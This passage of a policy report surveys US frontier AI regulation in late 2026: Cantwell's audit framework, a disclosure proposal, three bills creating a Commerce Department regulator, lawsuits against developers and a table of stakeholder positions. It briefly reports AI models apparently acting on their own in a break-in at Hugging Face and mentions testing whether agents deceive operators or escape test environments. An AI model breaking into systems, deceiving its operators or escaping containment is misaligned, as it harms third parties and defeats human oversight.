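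In practice this would be close to a licence, but the developer would need an auditor's confirmation instead of an official's permission. If a model's tests were unfinished on its planned release date, the developer would have to delay the release. Government and outside experts would also test models continuously. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing for nuclear or biological weapons might need national-security expertise, while outside testers might be better at checking whether an agent deceives its operators or escapes a test environment.

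The aide left enforcement for later negotiations, though it could include civil or criminal penalties. This is a large gap because an audit requirement with a small fine would let a rich developer release first and pay the fine afterwards, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum fine might have done.

Cantwell's plan would meet two of the three demands in the coalition letter of 16 September: binding standards set by the government, and independent audits. It also covers the use of AI in "consequential decisions", which the letter did not address and which civil-rights groups care about most. Open-source developers have more to worry about. The framework proposes special standards for open models to reduce catastrophic misuse, and says these should also give developers the clarity to strengthen American leadership in open-source AI. Whether the standards could do both depends on whether passing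 them would require safeguards that users cannot remove.

The White House and some congressional Republicans preferred voluntary standards. Cantwell was not part of Majority Leader John Thune's negotiations on a separate bill. Her framework has mattered more since the November elections, which gave Democrats control of the Senate and may make her chair of the committee again.

### Disclosing AI's part in AI research

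On 26 October, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The proposal would cover companies' internal use of models, which pre-release testing misses.

Disclosure is a lighter duty than ARI sought in May, when it asked for an office that could fine companies. The two requests are complementary because an office needs information before it can fine anyone. OpenAI's June blueprint and Cantwell's framework also address recursive self-improvement, and Cantwell's would require developers to report unsafe cases of it. The idea therefore has support from people who disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a release.

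It is difficult to decide what companies should disclose. A company might report that AI wrote nine-tenths of its code, but that would reveal little about the pace of research if people still chose every experiment and waited weeks for the results. It would be more useful to report how much sooner each project finished because of AI, but that is harder to measure and easier to slant. Without a common method, two companies could describe the same practice differently.

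### Three bills that keep stronger state laws

By 4 December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

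| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a release | The government, through the new regime in the Commerce Department | The government, which must approve a model before release | The commerce secretary |
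| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows the biggest change since the summer. Preemption had been the main objection to the Great American AI Act, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act had kept some preemption. Leaving stronger state laws in place removes that objection, but it also removes much of what industry hoped to get from a federal law.

Trahan may already have lost her Republican partner because of it. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the July bill, has not formally signed on to the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. His long support for preemption is a plausible reason, but he may have others. Maloy's support makes the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill of the three, though it would need many more Republicans to pass.

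Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would change the companies' work most. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. The evaluators would work inside the companies, so officials would depend less on results that developers chose to send them. That dependence was the main weakness of the Senate's duty of care. The government would need many more testers than CAISI has. The laboratories would have to be willing to admit them, and the government would have to keep them from leaving for jobs at the laboratories.

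The draft would also let CAISI, as Hashim and colleagues still call the agency, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. The agency could also require a set amount of human oversight, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. This is the first bill to take up the pacing that laboratory employees and Amodei had called for. A government limit would also spare the companies from having to agree on one among themselves, which might raise antitrust problems. But officials would need a good measure of capabilities before they could limit how fast capabilities grow, and researchers have not agreed on one.

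The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Meta had feared that SB 1047 would make it liable for what other people chose to do with its models. The SAFE AI Act's liability is narrower, so open-source developers may find it easier to accept.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. AI's hacking abilities would grow about twelvefold in that time if they kept doubling every five months, the rate the Institute for Progress authors estimated. But a testing office would need time to hire and train hundreds of people, so a shorter deadline might only have produced worse tests.

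Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three and call the bills' arrival an "immensely positive sign". They name no company, trade association or advocacy group for or against any of them in their comparison. Charlie Bullock and Samuel Hammond were among the named supporters of the July FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI endorsed part of it in September. Those endorsements do not necessarily apply to a bill that treats state law so differently.

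Judging by earlier positions, Anthropic could support any of the three bills in outline. MONITOR would be the hardest for OpenAI to support, because OpenAI's June blueprint left the release decision with the developer. NetChoice would probably object to these bills more strongly than it did to the June draft. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", a general aim that supporters of any of the three bills could cite.

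Some Republicans may be open to a compromise. Nathaniel Moran, who promoted the kill-switch law in September, argued in a December article that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan argued in the same series that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to provide safeguards.

### Taking the developers to court

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

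The suit asks for far more than mandatory testing. A licensing agency can examine models one at a time and approve the safe ones, whereas a court order against development would stop models that nobody had tested. A judge would also struggle to decide when development could resume without an expert body's report on the danger, which would again require testing.

Using executives' warnings as evidence could lead lawyers to advise companies to say less about danger in public. A testing law could limit this problem by requiring disclosure.

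OpenAI already faced a more conventional case, a class action over the Hugging Face break-in filed by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow, according to Duball. They allege that the break-in violated California's computer-fraud law and that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the models acted on their own. If a court agrees, developers will have a stronger financial reason to test models carefully even without a federal mandate.

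### Positions in early December 2026

Most of the statements below predate the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft, so they are not endorsements of either.

| Camp | Position | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX will hire outside auditors by 31 December | 3 December 2026, reported by Stan |
| Frontier developers: OpenAI | Mandatory testing and independent assessment for a handful of laboratories | 9 September 2026, Lehane |
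| Frontier developers: Anthropic | Mandatory testing, with government power to block unsafe models | 12 September 2026, reported by Berkowitz |
| Trade associations: NetChoice | One national standard, without "aggressive" audits | June 2026, NetChoice |
| Investors and open-source developers | No "premature restrictions" on open weights; no position on mandatory testing | 24 July 2026, open-weights letter |
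| Security think tanks: Carnegie Endowment authors | Safeguards that companies design, with disclosure and government checks | November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues |
| Civil-rights groups: Leadership Conference | Mandatory testing for bias | July 2026, Leadership Conference |
| Accountability groups: Public Citizen | A court order against further development of the most advanced models | 12 November 2026, reported by Claims Journal |
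| Safety advocates, with consumer and democracy groups | Binding federal standards, independent audits and no weakening of state law | 16 September 2026, coalition letter |
| Safety advocates: ARI | Disclosure of how companies use AI to develop new models | 26 October 2026, reported by DiMolfetta |
| Trump administration | Voluntary controls and private audits, with deadlines | 3 December 2026, reported by The Jerusalem Post |
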